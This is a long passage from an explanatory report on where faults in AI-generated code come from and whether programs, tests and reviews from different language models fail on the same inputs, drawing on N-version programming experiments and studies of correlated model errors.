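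The models still wrote the bug far more often than the fix. They wrote it most often when the training text contained the bug, while the presence of the fix in that text made little difference. This is the best observational evidence that models pick up particular bugs, but it doesn't fit the idea that they simply repeat whichever version is more common. The code above the buggy line may be part of the explanation. A programmer wrote it just before making the mistake, and it may make the mistake look like the natural next step.

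### Outdated interfaces

A trap is a less likely explanation when a model uses part of a library that no longer exists. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `urllib2`, which fetches web pages in Python 2 but doesn't exist in Python 3. A model that uses it in new code almost certainly learned the name from old code.

*Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that 37.4% of the library calls GPT-3.5 predicted were deprecated, meaning the library's maintainers advise against using them. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this figure doesn't describe current models. The same paper cites research in which programmers eventually replaced only 22% of deprecated calls, so many remain in public code for newer models to learn. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) describes earlier work that identified the age of the training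 text as the main reason models generate deprecated calls.

Looking up current documentation should help, but it doesn't prevent every mistake. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) describes a coding assistant that could search the web and still failed a task that depended on which version of a library was installed.

Outdated calls are probably the clearest case of inheritance in generated code, but they reflect the age of the code the model learned from rather than who wrote it. A model could learn to use `urllib2` from a hobbyist's old code just as well as from a bank's.

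### Human and generated faults side by side

If a model's code were an average of the code it learned from, it should have similar kinds and numbers of faults. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) had three models write new versions of about 507,000 Python and Java functions from public projects, using each function's description and first line. They then checked the code with tools that flag suspicious patterns without running it. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) added 280,518 C functions.

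The models are now old. The OpenAI model was an April 2023 version of GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, and the later gpt-oss-20B for C. The table shows how many times the checkers flagged some of the patterns.

| Flagged pattern | People | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: an input that the function never uses | 27,000 | 33,000 | 112,000 | 213,000 |
| Python: outside text might run as a system command | 2,200 | 13,400 | 10,900 | 7,300 |
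| Python: no proper check for unusual conditions | 13,200 | 1,500 | 500 | 8,200 |
| Java: debugging code left in | 1,900 | 5,700 | 17,500 | 4,700 |
| C: might write past the end of reserved memory | 29,200 | 22,500 | 16,800 | 14,200 |

The models' code had more of some faults than human-written code and fewer of others. The models also differed a lot from one another. DeepSeek-Coder left debugging code in almost four times as often as Qwen2.5-Coder, although both presumably learned from much the same public code.

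Some of these differences have little to do with training text. The models saw only a description and a first line, while the original programmer knew what each input was for, so it isn't surprising that the models left more inputs unused. The models' functions were also about half as long, which left less room for mistakes.

The human-written functions came from popular projects, which are probably tidier than public code in general, so the models may have learned some of their extra faults from less careful code that was not in the comparison.

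Similar faults in human and generated code would not settle the question either. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found a high correlation between the "smells", or signs of poor design, in human code and those in generated code, and inferred that smells in the training data were the cause. But an awkward task could lead both people and models to write awkward code, which would produce the same correlation.

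Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo also tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, on 600 of the tasks. Its functions were about as long as the human ones in Python and Java, but shorter in C. The checkers flagged 933 defects in its code and 947 in the human code. Training on public code evidently doesn't have to produce the short, formulaic functions that the older models wrote.

The checkers still found a possible security weakness in more of Opus 4.8's functions (30%) than human ones (23%). In Python, they flagged the system-command pattern 26 times in Opus 4.8's code and 8 times in the human code. The 600 tasks came from a set on which at least two older models had each triggered three or more warnings, so the results may overstate the gap on ordinary work.

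### Changing the training data

The best way to separate inheritance from a shared trap is to change only the training text. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) did this with a small version of DeepSeek-Coder. They gave it extra training on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, the predecessor of The Stack v2. A checker had flagged 4.98% of them for problems such as an outdated method of scrambling data or a web request with no time limit.

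They then trained the same starting model again without the flagged functions or the ones with syntax errors, which together made up just under 6% of the examples. Each version of the model wrote code for the same 551,641 functions.

| Version of the model | Flagged functions | Functions with syntax errors | HumanEval problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 7.09% | 15.45% | 39% |
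| Trained on all the examples | 5.85% | 7.13% | 51% |
| Trained on the cleaned examples | 2.16% | 6.68% | 50% |

Cleaning the examples cut the share of flagged functions by 63%, with no significant loss on HumanEval. Both versions had the same tasks, so a trap in the tasks can't explain the drop. The model must have learned many of these faults from the examples.

The study found that cleaning reduced maintainability problems, such as pointless code, by about 71%, but security problems by only about 45%, from roughly 5,000 to 2,800. Some of the remaining faults may come from the model's original training data, which the researchers couldn't clean.

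The experiment used the same checker to select what to delete and to measure the result, so it covers only faults that this checker detects. It also covers only one small model and one language.

Other experiments found effects in the same direction but of different sizes. Improta, Tufano and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that added vulnerable functions to training sets of fewer than 700 examples. The rate of vulnerable output rose faster than the rate in the training data, which would be amplification and not just inheritance. In *Taught by the Flawed* (2025), removing insecure code from the training data made the output only marginally more secure, but this is a weak test because the models rarely wrote correct programs.

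In a review of 114 papers on training data and code quality, He and colleagues found few that changed one property of the data while holding the rest constant. The effect on a leading model of late 2026 is therefore unknown. These experiments also do not isolate the effect of organisations, because the researchers selected code by its faults and not by who wrote it.

### Faults that the sources rarely contain

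In the cleaning experiment, 5.85% of the functions produced by the model trained on all the examples were flagged, compared with 4.98% of those in its training data. The faults in the model's code were of different kinds from those in the data, so the similar rates (*q* roughly equal to *p*) don't show that the model simply inherited them.

Breaches of good practice made up over half of the problems in the training data but only a quarter of those in the output. Maintainability problems rose from about a fifth of the problems in the training data to 65% of those in the output. Most of that rise came from two mistakes that are rare in human code. The model left the parentheses off function calls, and it wrote `if` statements that did the same thing whether or not the condition held.

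Invented packages are a better-known example. Programs often begin by loading packages from a public registry, and models sometimes name packages that the registry doesn't have. A model can't have copied such a name from a working program, because no working program depends on a package that never existed.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), Churilov gave nearly 40,000 programming requests to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist at the time. The average for commercial models in 2024 was 5.2%, so this fault has not gone away. The rate depends heavily on the models and the requests. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models invented 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended.

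All five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names. They may build plausible names from naming habits they learned, in which case they inherit the habit even though the name is new. A few names may come from old text, since at least 23 of the names the models suggested once belonged to packages that the registries later removed.

Later training can also suppress a fault that earlier training taught. The extra training on cleaned examples cut the small DeepSeek-Coder's rate of flagged functions from 7.09% to 2.16%, although its original training text stayed the same. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* edits a finished model directly to correct its outdated calls. A fault can therefore be common in the pretraining text and rare in the output, so it is risky to predict a model's mistakes from that text alone.

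### The same weakness in many programs

A model can write the same fault into many programs, wherever the fault comes from. In *Security of LLM-generated Code*, Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026) found vulnerabilities in the code of all seven models they tested, and most were of high or critical severity. In *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied applications written by six models. Each model's weaknesses recurred so regularly that the researchers could often predict them in new applications, even of kinds they had not used to find the pattern.

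Repeating the same fault across many programs changes the risk even if the average number of faults stays the same. Suppose 1,000 shops each run a program with one fault, and each fault has a 1% chance of stopping its shop on any given day. If the faults are unrelated, about ten shops stop each day, and more than 25 almost never stop on the same day. If all the shops have the same fault and the same event triggers it, all 1,000 stop together on about one day in 100, and none stop on the other days. The average is ten a day in both cases, but customers can't switch to another shop when all of them have stopped.

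Security weaknesses are worse in this respect because a person may trigger them, and someone who discovers a shared weakness in one shop has learned about every shop that has it.

Ordinary libraries also have shared weaknesses, but a library's maintainers can fix it once and send the fix to everyone. When a model has written the same weak code into 1,000 separate programs, each owner has to find and fix their own copy. But because the weakness is shared, all the owners know what to look for once somebody has described it.

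## Do programs from different models fail on the same inputs?

Since one shared fault can stop a thousand shops on the same day, an obvious precaution is to run several different programs side by side and compare their answers, which engineers call N-version programming. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, every program receives the same input, and another program, the voter, accepts the answer that most of them give. Chen and Avizienis proposed the method in 1978, copying a practice from hardware, where designers build three copies of a circuit so that one broken copy can't do harm.

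In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson describe two early uses, each with a pair of programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed by too much. Around Gothenburg, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red when two programs gave different results. Writing everything two or three times was expensive, which mostly confined the method to uses like these. Language models have made this much cheaper, and in 2026 several research groups tested whether generated programs fail independently enough for voting to work.

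### What voting needs

Suppose three programs each fail on 1% of inputs, and a majority vote decides the output. The vote fails when at least two programs fail on the same input. If the programs fail independently, so that one's failure on an input doesn't make another's more likely, any given pair fails together on 1% of 1% of inputs, or 0.01%. The chance that at least two of the three fail is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ for a failure rate *p*, or about 0.03% here. Voting would cut failures by a factor of more than 30.

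This looked so promising that some advocates argued that each program could be less reliable than usual. One suggestion was to order the programs by post from hobbyists. But the calculation is only as accurate as its assumption that the programs fail independently. A common-mode failure is one that several programs share on the same input, and the voter can't correct it if a majority share it.

### Twenty-seven students and a million tests

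In 1986 Knight and Leveson published an experiment that tested the assumption. Students at two American universities, nine at one and 18 at the other, each wrote their own version of the same program, a small part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, checks 15 conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

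Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares this experiment with a recent repeat. On two inputs, eight programs failed. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, so the shared failures did not come from one lecturer's teaching.

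Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not when the program compares only six significant digits. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The most experienced programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several mistakes that others also made.

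Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later studied the same programs in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*. They also found programs that failed on the same inputs despite containing apparently different mistakes, because certain special cases cause trouble in several parts of the solution. Programs that use different algorithms can therefore still fail on the same inputs.

Advocates of N-version programming objected to the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Some evidence suggests that better working methods help. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, cite a later experiment by Cai and colleagues in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner procedure greatly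 reduced the number of shared failures. Brilliant and colleagues, however, expected minor changes to the working environment to make little difference.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 how programs written by people who never communicate can fail on the same inputs. Their model assumes only that some inputs are harder than others.

For each input *x*, let *θ*(*x*) be the share of all the programs that teams might write which fail on *x*. Choose two of these programs at random, with no contact between their authors. The chance that both fail on *x* is *θ*(*x*)². The average of this over all inputs is

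average of *θ*² = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term on the right is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is never negative. Two programs from the same population therefore fail together at the independent rate only if every input is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty makes them fail together more often, even if neither was copied from the other.

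Suppose that half of all programs fail on each input in a particular 1% of the inputs, and the average failure rate is 1%. Those inputs account for half of all failures, and the rest are spread thinly over the other 99% of inputs.

| | All inputs equally hard | 1% of inputs defeat half of all programs |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 1% | 1% |
| Two programs both fail | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| At least two of three fail | 0.03% | 0.51% |

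Two programs fail together about 25 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, so voting among three programs only halves the failures. Adding more programs wouldn't help much, because on the hard inputs a majority vote among 51 programs is wrong as often as one among three. If 70% of programs failed on an input, voting among three would make failure more likely, since at least two of the three would fail 78% of the time.

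Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs from two different populations, such as teams with different methods. The variance then becomes a covariance, which measures how far the same inputs are hard for both populations. The covariance is negative when inputs that are hard for one population tend to be easy for the other, and a pair with one program from each then fails together less often than it would if the two failed independently.

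### The same task for coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five coding agents with a total of 23 models and asked each combination for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others produced no usable program.

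| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Mean failures per program, in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average, though Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 one, perhaps because the 1986 programmers were students. The agents' failures were clearly not independent either, whichever programming language they used. At least two of the Pascal programs failed together on 419 inputs, and the number was the same for the Python programs and for the Rust programs.

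Most of these failures came from one geometric mistake. Three of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of them, many programs calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 around (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle will report that they don't.

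Ron and colleagues then tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs. Voting reduced the mean number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The improvement depends heavily on one bad program, which accounts for 56% of all single-program failures. Without it, single programs would average about 173 failures, while groups of three would still average about 130, because two good programs outvote a bad one.

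Voting could not remove the circle mistake. The published totals are consistent with 18 of the 48 programs failing on the same 419 inputs. In that case, 5,406 of the groups contain at least two of the 18 and lose the vote on all 419 inputs. The mean across all groups is then 131 failures, which matches the result. On these inputs, voting reduces the failure rate only from 37.5% to about 31%, much as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

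But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed on any of the million inputs. Any one of them would have done at least as well as any voting group, although in ordinary work there is no reference program to show which program to pick.

### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single specification is a narrow basis for a general conclusion. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 contest problems, 12 models and five programming languages. It excluded problems that nearly all programs solved and those that nearly all failed. A program had to pass three basic tests to be included in a vote.

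They counted a vote as reliable on a problem only if the majority passed every test. On average, single programs reached 0.88, groups of three 0.90 and groups of five 0.91. (These are averages over problems. By a simple count, only about two thirds of the accepted programs passed every test.)

To judge whether a gain of 0.03 is small, Nogueira and colleagues calculated how much voting would have gained if each program had failed just as often but independently of the others. Groups of five achieved 0.44 of that gain, so with independent failures they would have reached roughly 0.95. The table shows this share for groups of five whose programs had something in common and for those whose programs did not.

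| What the programs share | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Style of request | 0.42 | 0.44 |

Asking one model five times therefore achieves only about a quarter of the possible gain. One request style asked for unconventional solutions, but it made almost no difference. Choosing the right models helped more. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain.

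Even so, no combination beat the best single model. The most reliable pair of models scored 0.97, and GPT-OSS alone scored 0.98. A voter gives every program the same weight, so two weaker programs can outvote a correct one. None of these models was among the most capable in late 2026, and a set of more evenly matched models might do better. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the strongest model by itself before paying for several.

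They also read about 650 faulty programs from 15 of the problems. Different patterns of failure often had the same cause. For example, one task was to decide whether equal values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them used totals, such as the size of the grid, and ignored where the values were. On another problem, 254 programs took too long on large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models didn't make this mistake.

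Test results can understate how much programs have in common, because two programs that pass and fail different tests may still share a misunderstanding that makes both fail in the same way on an input nobody has tried.

### One program by a person and one by a model

Almeida and colleagues compared programs from 14 models with human programs on three old contest tasks. The human programs were written before people routinely used models to write code, so no model can have influenced them. The researchers paired the programs and counted a failure only when both programs in a pair failed the same test. This is more lenient than a vote, because it assumes there is some other way to tell which of two different answers is right.

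Their measure is the average failure rate of one program divided by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail. If failures were independent, a pair of programs that each fail once in 10,000 tests would score 10,000. The table gives results for two of the tasks, each at one level of reliability.

| Pair | "3n+1" task, one failure in 10,000 | "Factovisors" task, one failure in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
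| Two people's programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two models' programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One of each | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Mixed pairs did best in almost all comparisons, which suggests that different inputs are hard for people and for models. In some groups of programs for the 3n+1 task, mixed pairs did better than they would if their two programs failed independently, a possibility that Littlewood and Miller had allowed for.

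The exact ratios are not very reliable. Most tasks had only 5,000 tests, so a group of programs can average one failure in 100,000 only if nearly all of them pass every test, and the few that fail determine the result. One combination of human programs with open models had a ratio of over 2.9 million. Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program.

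This caution also applies to Almeida and colleagues' finding about languages. Pairing a generated C++ program with a generated Java one gave a ratio of over 44,000 on the 3n+1 task, compared with about 4,800 for two generated programs in any language. They conclude that changing the language leads a model to build the program differently. The other two studies found little benefit from changing languages. The circle mistake shows why there may be none, since a misunderstanding of geometry is the same in Pascal and in Rust.

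The 3n+1 task provides a good example of a shared assumption. The program receives two whole numbers and must examine every number between them. In the tests, the first number ran from 1 to 100 and the second from 1 to 50. People's programs failed about 43% of the time on 3,725 of the 5,000 tests, which is exactly the number of tests in which the first number is larger. Many programmers had apparently assumed that the smaller number would come first, much as someone designing a sign-up form might assume that everyone has a surname.

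The open models did badly on the same 3,725 tests, but the commercial models failed only about 2.5% of the time. Almeida and colleagues note that people have long discussed such contest tasks online. The commercial models may have learned from those discussions to avoid this common human mistake.

On the third task, "Factors and Factorials", the result was reversed. Most human programs passed, but generated programs failed often on nearly every test. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models missed requirements such as the exact output layout, though the programs' calculations may have been correct.

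### Which baseline is fair?

All these studies compare the number of shared failures with the number expected if the programs failed independently. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, however, shared failures exceed that number whenever some inputs are harder than others. An excess is therefore weak evidence that the language models have anything in common beyond the task.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly. If their successes were independent, both would be right on 64 questions and both wrong on four, so they would agree about 68% of the time. But if 80 of the questions were easy for everybody and 20 were impossible, the models would agree every time, only because of the questions' difficulty.

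Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of multiple-choice results, one with 72 models and about 14,000 questions. Earlier researchers had found that models agreed far more than their accuracy alone would predict. When Jo and colleagues also allowed for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases agreement was slightly lower than predicted.

This reassuring result may depend on which models are compared, because the difficulty of a question has to be estimated from their answers. In a second experiment, OpenAI's models seemed to have nothing unusual in common when Jo and colleagues included only those models. When they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. If every model in a study has the same blind spot, the calculation will treat the questions they all miss as hard questions, and the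 blind spot will go undetected.

They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain any pattern of agreement, so no calculation can identify the fair baseline. The researcher has to decide which causes of agreement count as normal and check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices.

Their data are answers to exam questions, but the same problem arises with the 419 inputs in the launch task. If we estimate difficulty from the 48 generated programs, those inputs count as hard, and little excess remains. If we estimated it from a group of programmers who all knew which circle to use, they would count as easy, and the agents' failures would look like a shared defect.

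Independence is still the right comparison for an engineer deciding whether to use voting, because the promised reliability depends on it. Knight and Leveson wrote that, in operation, "it does not matter why programs fail on the same input". The relevant figure for this decision is the share of 0.44 from Nogueira and colleagues.

Nogueira and colleagues found that about 66% of pairs of faulty programs failed on the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on tests of extreme cases. Their calculation of chance assumes that all tests within each group are equally hard, so some of this overlap must come from difficulty alone. Testing the claim that models share failures because they share training text therefore requires a baseline that accounts for differences in difficulty.

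One of their comparisons largely controls for difficulty by using the same problems and tests. Programs from the same model achieved 0.24 of the possible gain, and programs from different models achieved 0.44. Difficulty can hardly explain all of that difference, so part of the overlap comes from the model itself. That part can't be attributed to training text alone, because five programs from one model also share its post-training and sampling settings.

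### Difficulty, wording or training?

Almeida and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text is a likely cause of the failures that different companies' models share, but they didn't test this. Hard tasks and ambiguous specifications could also cause these failures, and each cause would need a different remedy.

Ambiguity clearly caused some of the failures in the launch task. The specification's definition of an angle allows programmers to measure it in either direction. Both methods give the same answer in exact arithmetic, but not always when the program compares only six significant digits. Programs from one Gemini model measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program and failed on borderline cases. A clearer specification would prevent such failures, whoever writes the program.

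Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but the agents seem more at fault than this implies. The circle conditions require three points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of a given radius, which has only one meaning. Knight and Leveson had revised their specification after an earlier trial, and they likewise believed that none of the shared mistakes in their experiment came from ambiguities or deficiencies in it.

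This is still worth testing by giving different teams different specifications. Shape of Code knows of no published study of how much a common specification contributes to common mistakes. Kelly and Avizienis came close in the early 1980s. They used specifications in three specification languages and reported 21 related faults, but the same person had written all three specifications.

Programs written by people can help show whether agents share a mistake because the problem is hard or because of their training. The students of 1984 could not have learned from the web, so a mistake that they shared with the agents of 2026 would suggest that the geometry is hard. Ron and colleagues report that geometric calculations were also the main source of shared failures among the students. But the two shared mistakes that Knight and Leveson describe concern angles, and neither involves the choice of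 circle.

A mistake that many models make but people rarely make would be better evidence of a cause in the models. Among Almeida and colleagues' tasks, only "Factors and Factorials" shows such a mistake. If the models failed only because of the layout, describing the layout in more detail in the request should remove most of the failures. If the failures remained, the next step would be to look for the same mistake in the training text, which is possible only for models whose developers have published that text.

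## Can one model catch another's mistakes?

Most people building a booking page won't run several programs side by side and take a vote on their outputs. An easier and common practice is to have a model write tests for the finished program or review it. Either check helps only if its errors fall in different places from the code's errors.

Suppose the clinic's coding agent writes a function that takes an email address and returns the patient it belongs to. The function assumes that no two patients share an address. The agent then writes tests that create two patients with different email addresses, look up each one, and confirm that an unknown address returns nothing. Every test passes, and together they run every line of the function. A month later, a mother books an appointment for her daughter using the address they share, and the appointment is saved in the mother's record.

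### Tests that agree with the code

*Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) calls this a "circularity of error", because the tests take the code as the standard of correctness. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured the effect with five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They collected incorrect programs written by the models, with faults that were fairly hard to trigger, and had the models write tests. A test counted as catching a fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

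Tests written in the same conversation as the code caught about 14% of the faults, while tests written in a fresh conversation from the task description alone caught about 25%. Both sets executed more than 95% of the lines on average for every model, so coverage, the usual measure, would not have revealed the missed faults. Showing a model the description alongside the code barely helped, and asking it to reason step by step didn't help much either. Tests written from descriptions that the researchers had deliberately made vaguer still caught more faults than tests based on the code.

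So seeing the code considerably reduces the number of faults the model finds, and a fresh conversation avoids this. But the model still missed three quarters of the faults. Some were hard to find. Others probably came from assumptions the model makes every time it reads the description, so starting again won't remove them.

*Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether model-written tests catch the mistakes that people make. The researchers collected 1,840 contest problems, with an average of 37 wrong human programs each, and had three open models write 50 tests per problem. The tests often caught fewer than 60% of the wrong programs, and caught all of them on fewer than one problem in ten. When plotted, the errors in the models' programs clustered tightly, while the human errors were spread out. The models' programs also did better on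 the model-written tests than on the official contest tests, so the model-written tests missed some of the models' mistakes too.

### Do different models give the same wrong answer?

Whether a different model can catch the first one's mistakes depends on how often the two go wrong in the same way. Exams with several wrong options per question make this easy to count. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) did so using answers from two public leaderboards.

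| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| The same, if wrong answers were random | 13% | 33% |
| Change if one company made both models | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Change if both are one standard deviation more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

On HELM, accuracy matters far more than a shared developer to how often two models make the same mistakes. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

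But random guessing is a weak baseline, because people who write exams include tempting wrong options, and students who don't know the answer fall for them too. Errors in the answer key also partly explain the accuracy result. When two strong models are both marked wrong, it is more likely that the official answer is wrong and that the models agree because both are right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found correlations of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 when small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and could not distinguish models of one family from the rest. It lists similar training text, the questions themselves and errors in the answer key as possible causes.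 Errors in the answer key are unlikely to be the main cause, because removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the results little.

Shared errors bias the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company on HELM as a judge and used its answers as the answer key for all the others. This understated the accuracy of stronger models. It also overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the judge counted shared mistakes as correct, and this effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company. Similarly, a model reviewing the clinic's code would approve the function if it also assumed that addresses are unique.

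### How many opinions do ten judges provide?

Suppose *N* judges make errors of equal variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*. For independent judges it would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied this formula to models that bet on questions with one right and one wrong answer. When copies of a single model answered separately, their errors had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent models. Between models from four different families, the correlation was 0.40.

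| Error correlation | 3 judges | 10 judges | Any number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.40 (different models) | 1.7 | 2.2 | At most 2.5 |
| 0.68 (copies of one model) | 1.3 | 1.4 | At most 1.5 |

The betting results are consistent with the table. A market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B got 67.6% of the questions right, while one copy got 70.2%. Increasing the market to 40 copies made no real difference.

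In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) found almost the same figure for a mixed panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Differences in how hard the questions were, measured by how much people disagreed on them, explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's score and what independent judges would have scored. But the "right" answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, so any consistent difference between how models and people read a sentence counts as an error that all nine share.

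Ma and colleagues also apply the formula to tests, to explain why adding random tests stops helping. If each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault and the correlation between tests is 0.05, even a very large number of tests is equivalent to at most 20 independent ones, and the detection rate levels off at about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

The formula can't give the chance that every judge is wrong at once. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that for three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine this chance. Chen also measured it directly for 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about 5%, whereas an estimate based on the correlations gave about 2%. In a separate test of 18 models on 63 hard programming problems, all 18 failed the same five. These counts are small, but no method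 of choosing among the models' answers can solve those problems, because none of the answers is correct.

Multiple-choice exam results may even be too reassuring for programmers, because writing a program is much more like answering a question without being given options. When Chen put 79 science questions to models as multiple choice, each question was answered correctly by at least one model. Without the options, there were ten questions that no model answered correctly.

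### Is preference tuning the cause?

Begin and colleagues attribute correlated errors to preference tuning. They compared versions of Tulu 3 from before and after this stage, and the error correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. Later training with automatic rewards raised the small model's correlation by only 0.03, which is within the margin of error. Each comparison follows one model through one stage of training, so the results are good evidence that preference tuning made copies err together more often.

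It is much weaker evidence about different models. As a model becomes more consistent, it repeats its answers more often, including its mistakes. Lowering the temperature has the same effect, and in this study a drop from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation from 0.54 to 0.85. To show that preference tuning makes one company's model share another's mistakes, the researchers would have needed to measure the correlation between different models before and after tuning, but they measured it only on finished models. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a collection built around popular misconceptions, which models could have picked up in pretraining.

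### What a second reviewer adds

A second model can find mistakes. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 contest problems. The reviewer could rewrite a solution but not run it.

| Writer | No review | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 89.7% |
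| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5's programs improved mostly because they were reviewed at all. Its own review fixed 21 programs and broke six, while Claude's review fixed 26 and broke five. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it fixed three and broke 13. If the gains came from differences between the models, both mixed pairs should have improved. The better explanation is that Claude was the stronger model on these problems. Claude writing the program alone did slightly better than any arrangement that included GPT-5.5.

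*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) seems to give more support for mixing models. In 30 pieces of code and writing with 150 planted errors, one review by the model that wrote the pieces and one by another model together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so ability, rather than mixing, could again explain the gain. Planted errors are also a poor test of shared assumptions, because an assumption is a mistake its author didn't notice.

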